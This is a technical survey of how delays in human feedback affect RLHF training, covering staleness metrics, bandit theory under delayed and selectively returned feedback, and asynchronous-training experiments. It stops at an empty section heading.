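# Latency of Human Feedback in Online Training Loops

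## What feedback latency is and how it is measured

Feedback latency is the delay between a model producing an output and a person's judgement of that output becoming available for training. It can last seconds, hours or weeks, and it matters because the model may keep changing before the judgement arrives. Methods that shorten the delay also tend to change other things, such as how long each person looks at an output. Much of the difficulty in studying latency is separating its effects from the effects of these other changes.

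### How a model learns from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a good summary or a helpful answer. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible output. Given a prompt, the policy produces two or more outputs, and a person reads them and records which is best as a preference label. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked for comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) because they had found that people struggle to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

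There are far fewer labels than outputs. In that work, the policy produced two million outputs over a training run, and the largest runs had 60,000 labels. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose, and use its scores for the outputs that people don't have time to read. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, describes RLHF as a naturally online problem that developers mostly handle offline, because asking people about every response costs too much.

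Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ is

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. The labels constrain the scores only for the kinds of output that people compared, and the reward model extrapolates for other kinds.

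Next the policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. Pushed too far, this ends in overoptimization: the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, because the policy has moved to outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers restrain it with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In Ziegler and colleagues' version the policy $\pi$ trains on the adjusted reward

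$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is a reference model, here the language model as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write some output. The penalty on that output is then 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. One of its purposes, as Ziegler and colleagues explain, is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, which makes it a partial defence against old labels.

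People take no part in the innermost loop of this procedure. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked outputs for a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the policy's outputs at machine speed, however long the contractors had taken. Human latency affects the age of the labels used to train the reward model.

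### Offline, batched and online collection

Developers differ in how often they collect labels from people. In offline collection, they gather every label once, before the policy starts to train, so labelers see only the outputs of an initial model. In online collection, labels arrive continuously, on outputs of the policy as it changes. In batched collection, which falls between the two, developers gather a set of labels, train the policy, gather another set on the improved policy's outputs, and repeat. Sources use these terms differently. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes only between a fixed dataset and preferences gathered adaptively, so a project that collects labels in monthly rounds would count as online by that definition.

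Whether a project is closer to online or offline depends more on how it is run than on its design. The InstructGPT team could repeat the labelling and training steps as often as it liked, but most of its comparisons came from the early, supervised policies, which puts the project near the offline end. Commercial labelling lends itself to batches. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with specialised work such as mathematics or coding booked weeks ahead. By contrast, Rapidata's *Online RLHF* advertises human rankings within three to eight seconds. Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches after running an early online experiment with language models.

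This scale is separate from the distinction between on-policy learning, which uses outputs of the current policy, and off-policy learning, which uses outputs of an earlier or different one. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because offline data is nearly always off-policy, but online data can be off-policy too. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this combination, in which the policy keeps generating new outputs but has already been updated by the time it learns from them. Practitioners also use "on-policy" loosely. Lambert notes that, for preference data, it often means only that the outputs came from the same family of models.

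### Four quantities behind "fast feedback"

Turnaround time is the clock time between producing an output and having its label available for training. It includes time in the queue, the judgement itself, any quality checks and delivery.

Staleness is the number of updates the policy has had since it produced the output it is now learning from, whereas turnaround is measured in seconds. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes staleness by subtracting version numbers. For example, if the policy is at version 8 and the batch holds outputs from versions 5 and 7, their staleness is 3 and 1. An output can become stale while the model is still writing it or after it is finished. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures staleness from these two periods separately, and each update adds one to the staleness of every finished output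 still waiting to be used for training. With human labels, the wait will usually add far more staleness than the writing, since models write in seconds or minutes and people may answer days later.

Judging time is the time one person spends on one judgement. Turnaround can fall sharply while judging time stays the same. At ten seconds per comparison, one labeler needs about 83 minutes to judge 500 comparisons, while 500 labelers working at once need ten seconds. Judging time can also change without affecting turnaround. If a vendor delivers on Fridays, a labeler can spend ten seconds or ten minutes on an item without changing the delivery date.

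Outcome delay is the time before the person judging an output can see its consequences. It is almost zero for a joke, but advice about a pension may take decades to prove good or bad, and hiring more labellers does not shorten that. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises RLHF for treating preferences as something people can settle on the spot, and so training models toward immediate approval. A long turnaround does not solve this problem, because someone who judges an output from the text alone after it has spent two weeks in a queue knows no more about how the advice worked out than someone who judged it within seconds. A user who tried the advice last year and reports the result today supplies an informed label, regardless of the developer's labelling system.

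### Converting clock time into staleness

Turnaround and staleness are linked by the pace of training. While training continues during the wait,

$$\text{staleness} \approx \frac{\text{turnaround time}}{\text{time per update}}$$

This example assumes an update every 60 seconds, which is realistic for a small model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 50.4 seconds for a full on-policy training step on Qwen3-1.7B. Training can either continue while labels go stale or pause after each update until the next labels arrive, which eliminates staleness but leaves the hardware idle. The table shows the calculations for both choices.

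| Turnaround | Staleness if training continues | Idle time if every update waits | Time for 1,000 updates if every update waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | less than 1 update | 12% | 19 hours |
| 5 hours | 300 updates | 99.7% | 209 days |
| 2 weeks | about 20,000 updates | over 99.99% | 38 years |

Without any waiting, the thousand updates would take about 17 hours. With a latency of eight seconds, the choice hardly matters. With a latency of two weeks, neither option is usable as it stands, so slow labels are usually collected in batches. A team might pause four times in a thousand updates and collect many labels at each pause, for a total wait of eight weeks. The data still becomes stale, because only the first update after a pause learns from the current policy's outputs, and the 250th learns from outputs 249 updates old. Noukhovitch and colleagues built their experiments around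 this pattern, generating enough outputs for up to 64 updates at a time, and likened it to the labelling rounds Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models.

Latency measured in updates depends on how long each update takes as well as how quickly people label. A five-hour delay spans 300 updates if each takes one minute, and 30 if each takes ten minutes. If better hardware cuts the update time to ten seconds, labels from people working at the same pace arrive 1,800 updates old.

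*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) studies a reinforcement learning method that compares outputs within a group. It reports that developers typically make about 4 updates from each set of generated outputs, and it raises that number to as many as 1,024. Its full runs had 4,096 updates, which would take under three days at one minute per update. The main experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues had 256, which would take a little over four hours at the same rate. A five-hour turnaround would therefore miss the whole of the shorter run, and a two-week turnaround would miss both. Neither run has as many as the 20,000 updates in the table, so labels that slow could only inform the next run.

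Teams can also estimate staleness from the backlog. By Little's law, from queueing theory, the average number of items waiting in a steady system equals the rate at which they leave times the average wait. If each update uses 512 labelled outputs and about 150,000 outputs are out with labelers, labels take about 300 updates to come back. A growing backlog means growing staleness, even if every labeler works at the same speed as before.

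The same staleness count can represent different amounts of change, however. Three hundred small updates may change the policy less than ten large ones. Li and colleagues therefore supplement the version count by comparing the probability the policy now gives to the words of an old output with the probability it gave them when it generated them. This is probably the better measure for human feedback where developers have kept the records, since a label's usefulness depends on how much the policy has changed.

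### Two routes from a label to the policy

What an old label does to a policy depends on how the label reaches it.

The first way delayed feedback can harm training is through the reward model. The policy learns from outputs it has just written, but the reward model that scores them may have been trained on labels that are months old. Those labels remain valid for the outputs that people compared, and Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on all the labels gathered so far. But as the policy changes, it writes kinds of output that nobody compared, and the reward model must extrapolate to score them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs gives a statistically inconsistent estimate for the later policy. More labels of the same old kind would not remove this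 error, which carries over into the policy update. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) likewise ties overoptimization to policies drifting beyond the data on which their reward models were trained.

Reweighting existing labels is another remedy, besides collecting new ones. The 2025 work periodically retrained the reward model on existing labels, giving more weight to those whose outputs the current policy would be likely to produce, and got better summaries and chat responses than the baselines. Some of the benefit of fresh feedback may therefore be available without faster labellers, though reweighting cannot supply judgements on kinds of output absent from the data.

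In the second route, the label directly changes the probabilities of the outputs that the person judged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works this way when people supply the comparisons. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\rho(y \mid x))$, so the policy learns from each pair without a separate reward model. A developer can also use a person's verdict as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. On this route, an old label may be accurate but useless because the policy no longer produces the labeled output.

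Training on old outputs can also do harm. To learn from an old output as though it were new, many algorithms multiply its influence by an importance ratio, which is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. An output whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and a few such outputs can dominate a batch. Capping the weights stabilizes training but introduces bias, as He and colleagues show. Tian and colleagues found another failure when they made 1,024 updates from one set of outputs. With loose caps, training kept lowering the probability of low-scoring outputs that the policy had already almost stopped producing, and after a good start it collapsed. They traced the harm to the later words of those outputs, which followed openings the current policy would almost never generate. Training became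 stable once they excluded such outputs.

The effect of feedback latency depends on whether labels train the policy directly or train a reward model. When they train the policy directly, each label is useful only briefly, so any delay immediately reduces its value. A reward model can keep applying old judgements, so new labels need to arrive before the policy has changed too much for the old ones to remain relevant. An experiment on one route therefore doesn't establish how much latency matters on the other.

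Feedback latency raises three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether fresher feedback changes what the policy learns or only how soon it learns it. The second is whether the policy or the reward model overfits when it updates rapidly on small sets of recent labels. The third is whether labels get worse when people have to judge quickly, or before they can see how an output turned out.

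## What theory predicts about delayed and selectively returned feedback

Most of the theory of delayed feedback concerns bandit problems. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and later sees a reward for that option alone. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with picking the best option every time. If the best option succeeds 60% of the time, each pick of an option that succeeds 50% of the time adds 0.1 to the regret. When a learner gradually settles on the best option, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, means the learner never settles on the best option.

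Bandits leave out almost everything about a language model, but they let a mathematician vary the delay while everything else stays the same.

### What waiting costs

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds to the regret when each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial case, where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, delay multiplies the regret.

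For stable rewards, their proof takes a learner built for immediate feedback and gives it a queue of results for each option. When the learner picks an option, it receives a result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps playing the option until a result arrives. Results for the same option are interchangeable, so the learner behaves exactly as it would without delay. The only waste is the extra plays made while waiting, which gives the bound

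$$R_{\text{delayed}} \le R_{\text{immediate}} + \sum_i \Delta_i G_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i$ is the expected value of the largest number of results outstanding for it at any time. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a delay of 500 rounds, the extra regret is at most 50, whether the run lasts ten thousand rounds or ten million.

An additive penalty from delay can still be large. A run of 1,000 updates with 512 outputs each would produce 512,000 outputs. The 150,000 outputs out with labelers in the earlier example would be 29% of that total, so the penalty would have little time to shrink.

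For adversarial rewards, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the learner for each outstanding result. A delay of 500 rounds needs 501 copies, each of which learns from about one round in 501. If regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of rounds, using these copies raises the bound about 22-fold. A later paper, *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025), proves a bound in which delay adds a separate term proportional to the square root of the sum of all delays. That term keeps growing during the run, whereas delay adds only a fixed amount of regret when rewards are stable.

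A simulation in *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (2022) fits this pattern. In a stable environment, learners whose feedback was delayed by an average of 900 to 1,000 steps took longer to converge, but after about 10,000 steps they received roughly as much reward as the learner without delay. In a seasonal environment, the drift clearly affected total reward.

The effect of delay also depends on the learning rule. A rule that always picks the most promising option may spend a whole delay on one poor option before any feedback shows that it is poor, then do the same with the next. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that the resulting loss can grow with the number of options. A rule that tries all the surviving options equally and drops those that are clearly worse avoids this.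 Its loss depends on the median delay, so a few very late results do little harm. This helps because real delays can be very uneven. Yi, Kang and Li (2024), in *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, cite advertising data in which half of the feedback arrived within 24 hours but 13% took two weeks.

A label on one output of a language model also changes the estimates for many others. Linear bandits share this property, because the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features and every result helps to estimate the same weights. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* that delay still only adds a term to the regret, and that this term doesn't grow with the number of features if the delay is independent of the reward. If the delay depends on the reward, the term grows with the square root of the number of features.

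For a related family of problems, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the regret into the regret without delay and a term for how far the learner's predictions drift while it waits for feedback. This supports measuring staleness by how much the policy has changed, as well as by the number of updates.

### When the result affects the delay

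Most of these results assume that positive and negative feedback arrive equally quickly, but often they don't. A user whose generated program crashes may complain within a minute, while one whose program works may report success a week later or never. The feedback received so far then makes the generated programs look worse than they are. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that the bias can run in opposite directions for different options, so the best option can look worse than a poor one.

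Their remedy is to widen the margin of error to allow for all the feedback that hasn't arrived. Slow results then do much more harm, because the relevant delay is the time by which nearly all the feedback is in, rather than the median. With a gap of 0.1 between the best two options, their bound depends on the time needed for 97.5% of results to return.

If too much feedback never returns, learning can become impossible. Suppose that people rate two styles of answer as good or bad, that 10% of the ratings for each style never arrive, and that half of those that do arrive are good. If all the missing ratings for style A are good and all those for style B are bad, A's true success rate is 55% and B's is 45%. If the reverse is true, B is better by the same margin. The data are identical in both cases, so any learner must lose at least 0.05 per round on average in one of them. Han (2026) proves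 in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* that regret can grow linearly once the missing share is as large as the gap between the options.

Below that limit, Han's algorithm learns by counting every pending result as a complete success until it arrives. It doesn't need any feedback on the best option, because an option with no returned results is treated as perfect and stays in use, while failures come back from the inferior ones. The guarantee therefore depends on how quickly those failures come back.

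### Late comparisons

Preference labels compare outputs, so the closest bandit model is the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options and receives the result of comparing them. Delay creates a new problem if the system records a missing comparison as a zero, since zero also means the second option won. Yi and colleagues studied this case on six datasets, including tennis results and sushi preferences, with an average delay of 100 rounds. A standard algorithm that treated every zero as a win for the second option failed to converge on any of them. Their corrected algorithms converged, but require the delay distribution, or at least its mean.

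*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to options described by features, as a reward model would describe outputs. In its model, people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the underlying reward is either a weighted sum of the features or a function that a neural network can approximate. Each comparison arrives within a window of $M$ rounds with a known probability $p$, and any that arrive later count as missing.

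The algorithm first picks the option with the highest estimated reward. It then picks an opponent that also looks good, with a bonus for uncertainty about how it compares with the first option. To correct for missing comparisons, it counts each observed win for the first option as $1/p$ wins, where $p$ is the probability that a result arrives in time. If $p$ is 0.8 and the first option would win 60 of 100 comparisons, about 48 of those wins arrive in time, and counting each as 1.25 wins restores the total to about 60.

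In the linear version with $m$ features, regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $(M/p)\,m\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a window of $M = 100$ rounds and $p = 0.8$, this bound is 125 times as large as with immediate feedback. The actual increase in regret is probably far smaller, because the proof assumes that all the comparisons from the last $M$ rounds could mislead the learner in the worst possible way. One of Yi and colleagues' algorithms, for a fixed list of options, has a bound in which delay adds to the regret rather than multiplying it.

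Wang and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on 29 tasks in which the learner had to find the best of 500 prompts for a language model. The prompts' accuracy determined their reward, so the tests involved no human judgments. The method had lower regret than one that left out pending comparisons and one that filled them in with the model's guesses. The advantage over leaving them out is puzzling because both methods receive the same labels. If every comparison has the same chance of arriving, the ones that arrive are a fair sample, so leaving out the rest loses data but doesn't introduce bias.

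### Selection by speed

People may take longer to compare two options that are close, so the assumption that every comparison has the same chance of arriving is doubtful. Yi and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say their analysis could allow for it, but for simplicity they assume delay is independent of the pair. Wang and colleagues use a single value of $p$, so delay can't depend on the item in their model.

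Suppose a developer sends out 100 comparisons, 70 easy and 30 hard, and closes the batch at a time limit, as some services do when they return partial results. By then, 90% of the easy comparisons and 30% of the hard ones have come back. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this imbalance by weighting each returned label by 1 divided by its chance of being returned. An easy label then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 labels, and a hard one as 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

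| | Sent | Returned | Weighted by each type's return rate | Weighted by the overall return rate of 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 63 | 70 | 87.5 |
| Hard | 30 | 9 | 30 | 12.5 |
| Hard share | 30% | 12.5% | 30% | 12.5% |

Weighting each item type by its own return rate restores the original mix. Using a single rate for all items, as Wang and colleagues' method does, leaves the share of hard items at 12.5%.

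Selectively returned feedback can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons are easy and 30 are hard, and labels come back for 63 of the easy ones but only nine of the hard ones. If short answers win 60% of the easy comparisons and 20% of the hard ones, they win 48% overall but 55% of the comparisons with returned labels. A learner that uses only the average would choose the wrong style. A reward model that can tell easy prompts from hard ones is less likely to make this mistake because it can learn a separate preference for each, but it has only nine hard examples to learn from instead of 30.

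Weighting also magnifies mistakes, because nine people's judgements now stand in for 30 and any mistake among them counts more than three times. The 72 weighted labels are about as informative as 56 equally weighted ones. The developer also has to know the return rates, which means letting some comparisons run past the cutoff to see what comes back. If no hard comparisons return in time, weighting can't make up for their absence. Even correct rates won't help if the hard comparisons that come back quickly are the ones people judged carelessly.

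A system that trains continuously has a milder form of this problem even if it never discards a late label. Labels for the easy comparisons from the current policy arrive first, and the policy has changed by the time labels for the hard ones arrive.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Delay can also cause harm when every label is accurate and none is missing. Let $x(t)$ be how far a model's answers exceed the length people want, and suppose each update corrects for the error observed $d$ updates earlier:

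$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

Here $k$ is the size of the correction. If answers start ten words too long and $k = 1$, one update removes the error when there is no delay. With a delay of one update, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeat. With a delay of two, they run 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, and the swings keep growing. Because the feedback is about earlier answers, the updates keep shortening answers that are already the right length.

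The error dies out only if

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

This condition goes back to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), a population biology paper. *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) restates it. The limit on $k$ is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one update, about 0.15 with a delay of ten, and about 0.005 with a delay of 300.

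According to *At Stability's Edge* (2019), the same equation describes neural networks that train on delayed gradients near a minimum, with $k$ as the learning rate multiplied by the curvature. To keep training stable, the learning rate must shrink in proportion as the delay grows, which slows training. For gradient descent without noise, *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that continuing to update during the delay is no better than waiting for each step's result before taking the next.

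The loop illustrates how a delayed correction can overshoot, but it does not model language-model training, where KL penalties and caps on updates limit each change. Preference labels also differ from the complaints in the example because they can stay true after the policy has changed. The danger with preference labels is that the reward model extrapolates beyond them. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of 200-word and 300-word answers may reward 20-word answers, which nobody has judged.

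### Why labels on current outputs add more

A fixed dataset contains few examples of outputs that the original policy rarely produced. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 outputs, a dataset of 10,000 labeled outputs will contain about ten examples of it. If training raises that rate to one in ten, 1,000 newly labeled outputs will contain about 100. Theorists use the term coverage for how well the data represent the outputs that a good policy would produce.

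For DPO, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds that the error from training on a fixed dataset of $n$ labels shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is larger when coverage is worse. Offsetting a hundredfold increase in $C$ therefore takes a hundred times as many labels. Labels on the current policy's outputs improve the policy, which then produces more informative outputs for the next batch, so the error can fall much faster.

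This gain comes from repeated rounds of collection, and the analysis assumes that each batch is drawn from the current policy. Turnaround limits how many rounds fit into a project. A six-week contract allows about six rounds with weekly deliveries and about 40 with daily deliveries. Spreading the same labelling budget over more rounds leaves fewer labels for each, so the gain may not keep growing.

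Fresh labels can still be uninformative if people compare the wrong outputs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines algorithms that explore by favouring outputs whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain. In an example with one good output and two equally bad ones, one existing algorithm may keep producing the two bad outputs for people to compare, which reveals nothing about the good one. With a maximum reward of 1 and a KL penalty strength of 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds.

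Li and Yan's solution is to compare an output of the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this keeps regret manageable, but only in a simplified model that has no prompts and where every label returns before the next update.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

Online collection changes which outputs people judge, and their experience of the model may also change what they want. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models that influence the data they later learn from. A developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to it and repeats. The process has reached a stable point when retraining returns the same model.

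Suppose users prefer answers of 100 words plus half the length they currently receive, and each retraining sets the length to what they prefer. Starting from 100 words, answers lengthen to 150, 175 and then 187.5 words, approaching 200. If users instead prefer 100 words plus 1.1 times the current length, answers go from 100 to 210 to 331 words and keep growing.

The general theorem has three assumptions. The loss must have a single minimum with curvature of at least $\gamma$. Its gradient must change by no more than $L$ per unit of change in the model or the data. And the data must shift by no more than $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in the model. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining can diverge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*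 (2026), a survey of the field, also finds no guarantee of convergence when one is missing. Neural networks generally violate the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that retraining a language model will converge.

Convergence depends on the number of rounds, so faster feedback makes a stable system settle sooner and an unstable one diverge sooner. In the first length example, six rounds bring the model within two words of 200. Those rounds could take six weeks or six hours, as long as users' tastes adapt that quickly. A stable point isn't necessarily a good one, since users who have learned to expect 200 words may be no better served than they were with 100.

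Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge faster and on a wider class of problems. Suppose users react against the current style, so that their preferred response length is 440 words minus 1.2 times the current length. If the model starts at 100 words and is retrained on only the latest data, its response length goes to 320, then 56, then 373, and the swings keep growing. If the last two rounds are pooled equally, the swings shrink and the length settles around 200 words. Even a developer who gets fresh labels quickly may therefore do better by keeping some old ones.

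### Where people depart from the assumptions

People's preferences can depend on what they believe about the model, although much of this theory treats a label as a noisy measurement of a fixed preference. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A labeler who has watched a model improve might therefore judge the same pair of outputs differently than they did a month earlier. The old label would then no longer be accurate, and gathering more labels of the same age wouldn't correct it.

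The theory also usually assumes that labelers' errors are independent, so that they cancel out as labels accumulate. But shared errors persist however many labels are collected, as when unclear instructions lead everyone to misjudge the same 10% of comparisons. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting several sources of labels depart from an ideal labeler, up to a fixed total, and proves that no algorithm can entirely avoid the resulting loss. Faster turnaround doesn't reduce shared errors unless someone uses the time saved to find and fix their cause.

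## Experiments that train on outdated samples with automatic scoring

Researchers can measure how staleness affects a language model by training it on outputs it generated several updates earlier. A program scores each output immediately and by the same standard throughout, so researchers can vary staleness without changing the feedback. Experiments with human labelers can't separate staleness from changes in feedback as cleanly, because labelers who answer sooner may also answer differently.

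Most of this research is meant to keep hardware busy. In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of outputs and learns from it before generating the next, so machines reserved for one job stand idle during the other. In asynchronous training, both jobs run at once, and the policy learns from outputs that an earlier version of it generated. Outputs that wait for human labels become outdated in the same way.

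### A controlled test on summaries

Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how outdated the training samples were on a task built around human preferences, summarizing Reddit posts. A "gold" reward model with 6.7 billion parameters replaced human labelers. It relabeled a dataset of paired summaries, which was then used to train a smaller reward model. The policy, with 410 million parameters, trained against the smaller model, and the gold model scored the results. The policy therefore learned from an imperfect copy of the true standard, as in ordinary RLHF.

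Each run had 256 updates, and each update used 512 summaries. The experimenters varied N, the number of updates made on each batch of summaries the policy generated. With N = 1, the policy generated 512 summaries, trained on them, and then generated the next 512. With N = 64, it generated 32,768 summaries at a time and needed only four batches, so the oldest summaries were 63 updates old when it trained on them.

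With PPO, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries was nearly the same at N = 1 and N = 2, then declined as N grew. Online DPO tolerated staleness best and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. It has the policy write two summaries of each post, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and trains on the pair. To check whether the second summary alone explained this tolerance, the experimenters trained a policy to imitate the better of two summaries. That policy did not tolerate staleness well, so the benefit probably comes from learning from the contrast between the two.

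Larger policies also tolerated outdated samples better. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with N = 64 finished close to the best result, whereas at 410 million the runs with N = 16 and N = 32 finished far from it. Enlarging the reward model reduced overoptimization but did not make the policy more tolerant of outdated samples. More accurate labelers might not either, because their accuracy doesn't affect how much the policy has changed since it generated an output.

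A lag of one update caused no measurable loss in quality. With GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained asynchronously won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as its synchronously trained counterpart, and training took 38% less time.

### Importance weights and clipping

Weighting each old output by its importance ratio corrects, on average, for changes in the policy since it generated that output. The ratio is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For long outputs, the weights vary widely because an output's ratio is the product of the ratios of its words. If each of 300 words has become 1% more likely, the weight is $1.01^{300}$, or about 20.

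Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted outputs that would be as informative as the weighted batch:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one output in a batch of eight has a weight of 20 and the others have weights of 1, the effective sample size is 1.8. Truncated importance sampling caps large weights. Capping this one at 2 raises the effective sample size to 7.4, but the output then counts for a tenth of what the exact correction requires.

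In their tests on competition mathematics, a cap of 8 postponed failure longer than the other caps and filters, but training still collapsed with outputs up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the policy changed abruptly and its accuracy dropped. Their remedy reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its usual value, the learning rate halves. This change and a less noisy baseline for judging which outputs did well together kept training stable at lags of up to 128 updates. At a lag of ten, the model solved 71.6% of the test problems, against 72.0% without lag, and used 31% fewer GPU hours.

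PPO uses a different safeguard, as does GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same prompt. Both apply a clip to each word. Let $w$ be the word's importance ratio and $A$ its advantage, which is positive if the output scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. The policy trains to increase

$$\min\left(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)$$

where the clip replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once a word in a good output has become more than 20% more likely than when the policy wrote it, that word no longer contributes to the update. A word in a bad output stops contributing once it has become more than 20% less likely.

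### Slower learning or different learning

As a policy trains, its win rate rises and it moves away from its starting point. Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against that distance and found that PPO runs at every N followed the same general curve, but runs with staler outputs moved along it more slowly. By these two measures, a policy trained on old outputs resembled an earlier stage of a policy trained on fresh ones.

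Clipping probably explains much of the slowdown. Just after a collection, every word has a ratio of 1 and contributes fully, but dozens of updates later, many words have ratios outside the clipping limits and no longer contribute to training. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as staleness increased, clipping affected more words and the policy's outputs lost variety faster. When Tian and colleagues made 1,024 updates from each collection, the standard clip kept training stable but made accuracy plateau at a lower level.

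The PPO result suggests that moderate staleness affects how fast a policy learns more than what it learns. But every run stopped after 256 updates, so the experiment can't show whether the stale runs would eventually have caught up. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would. It compares alternating phases of generation and training with a streaming design, in which the generators adopt each new version of the policy immediately, even midway through an output. Streaming improved efficiency and raised the level at which performance was predicted to plateau. The paper attributes this to fresher data, although within the streaming design a maximum lag of eight updates did as well as four.

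Reusing outputs has a different effect from training on outdated ones. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried making two or three updates on the same batch, as a team might while waiting for slow labels. The two smaller policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of outputs. At every size, though, reuse meant that the policy had to move further from its starting point to reach a given win rate.

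An accident in Pan (2026), *Probe the Harness*, separated the effects of age and reuse more clearly. The training program was meant to supply outputs up to 32 updates old, but while its queue filled, it used the same 48 outputs for the first 33 updates. All four runs with truncated importance sampling later fell to almost zero reward. After Pan changed the queue to supply a new batch for every update, with the same schedule of ages, runs with that method learned steadily and solved about 68% of held-out problems. A method that ignored the old probabilities did about equally well with either queue. With some methods, repeating a small batch can therefore ruin a run that would have tolerated more varied data of the same age.

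### Objectives without importance weights

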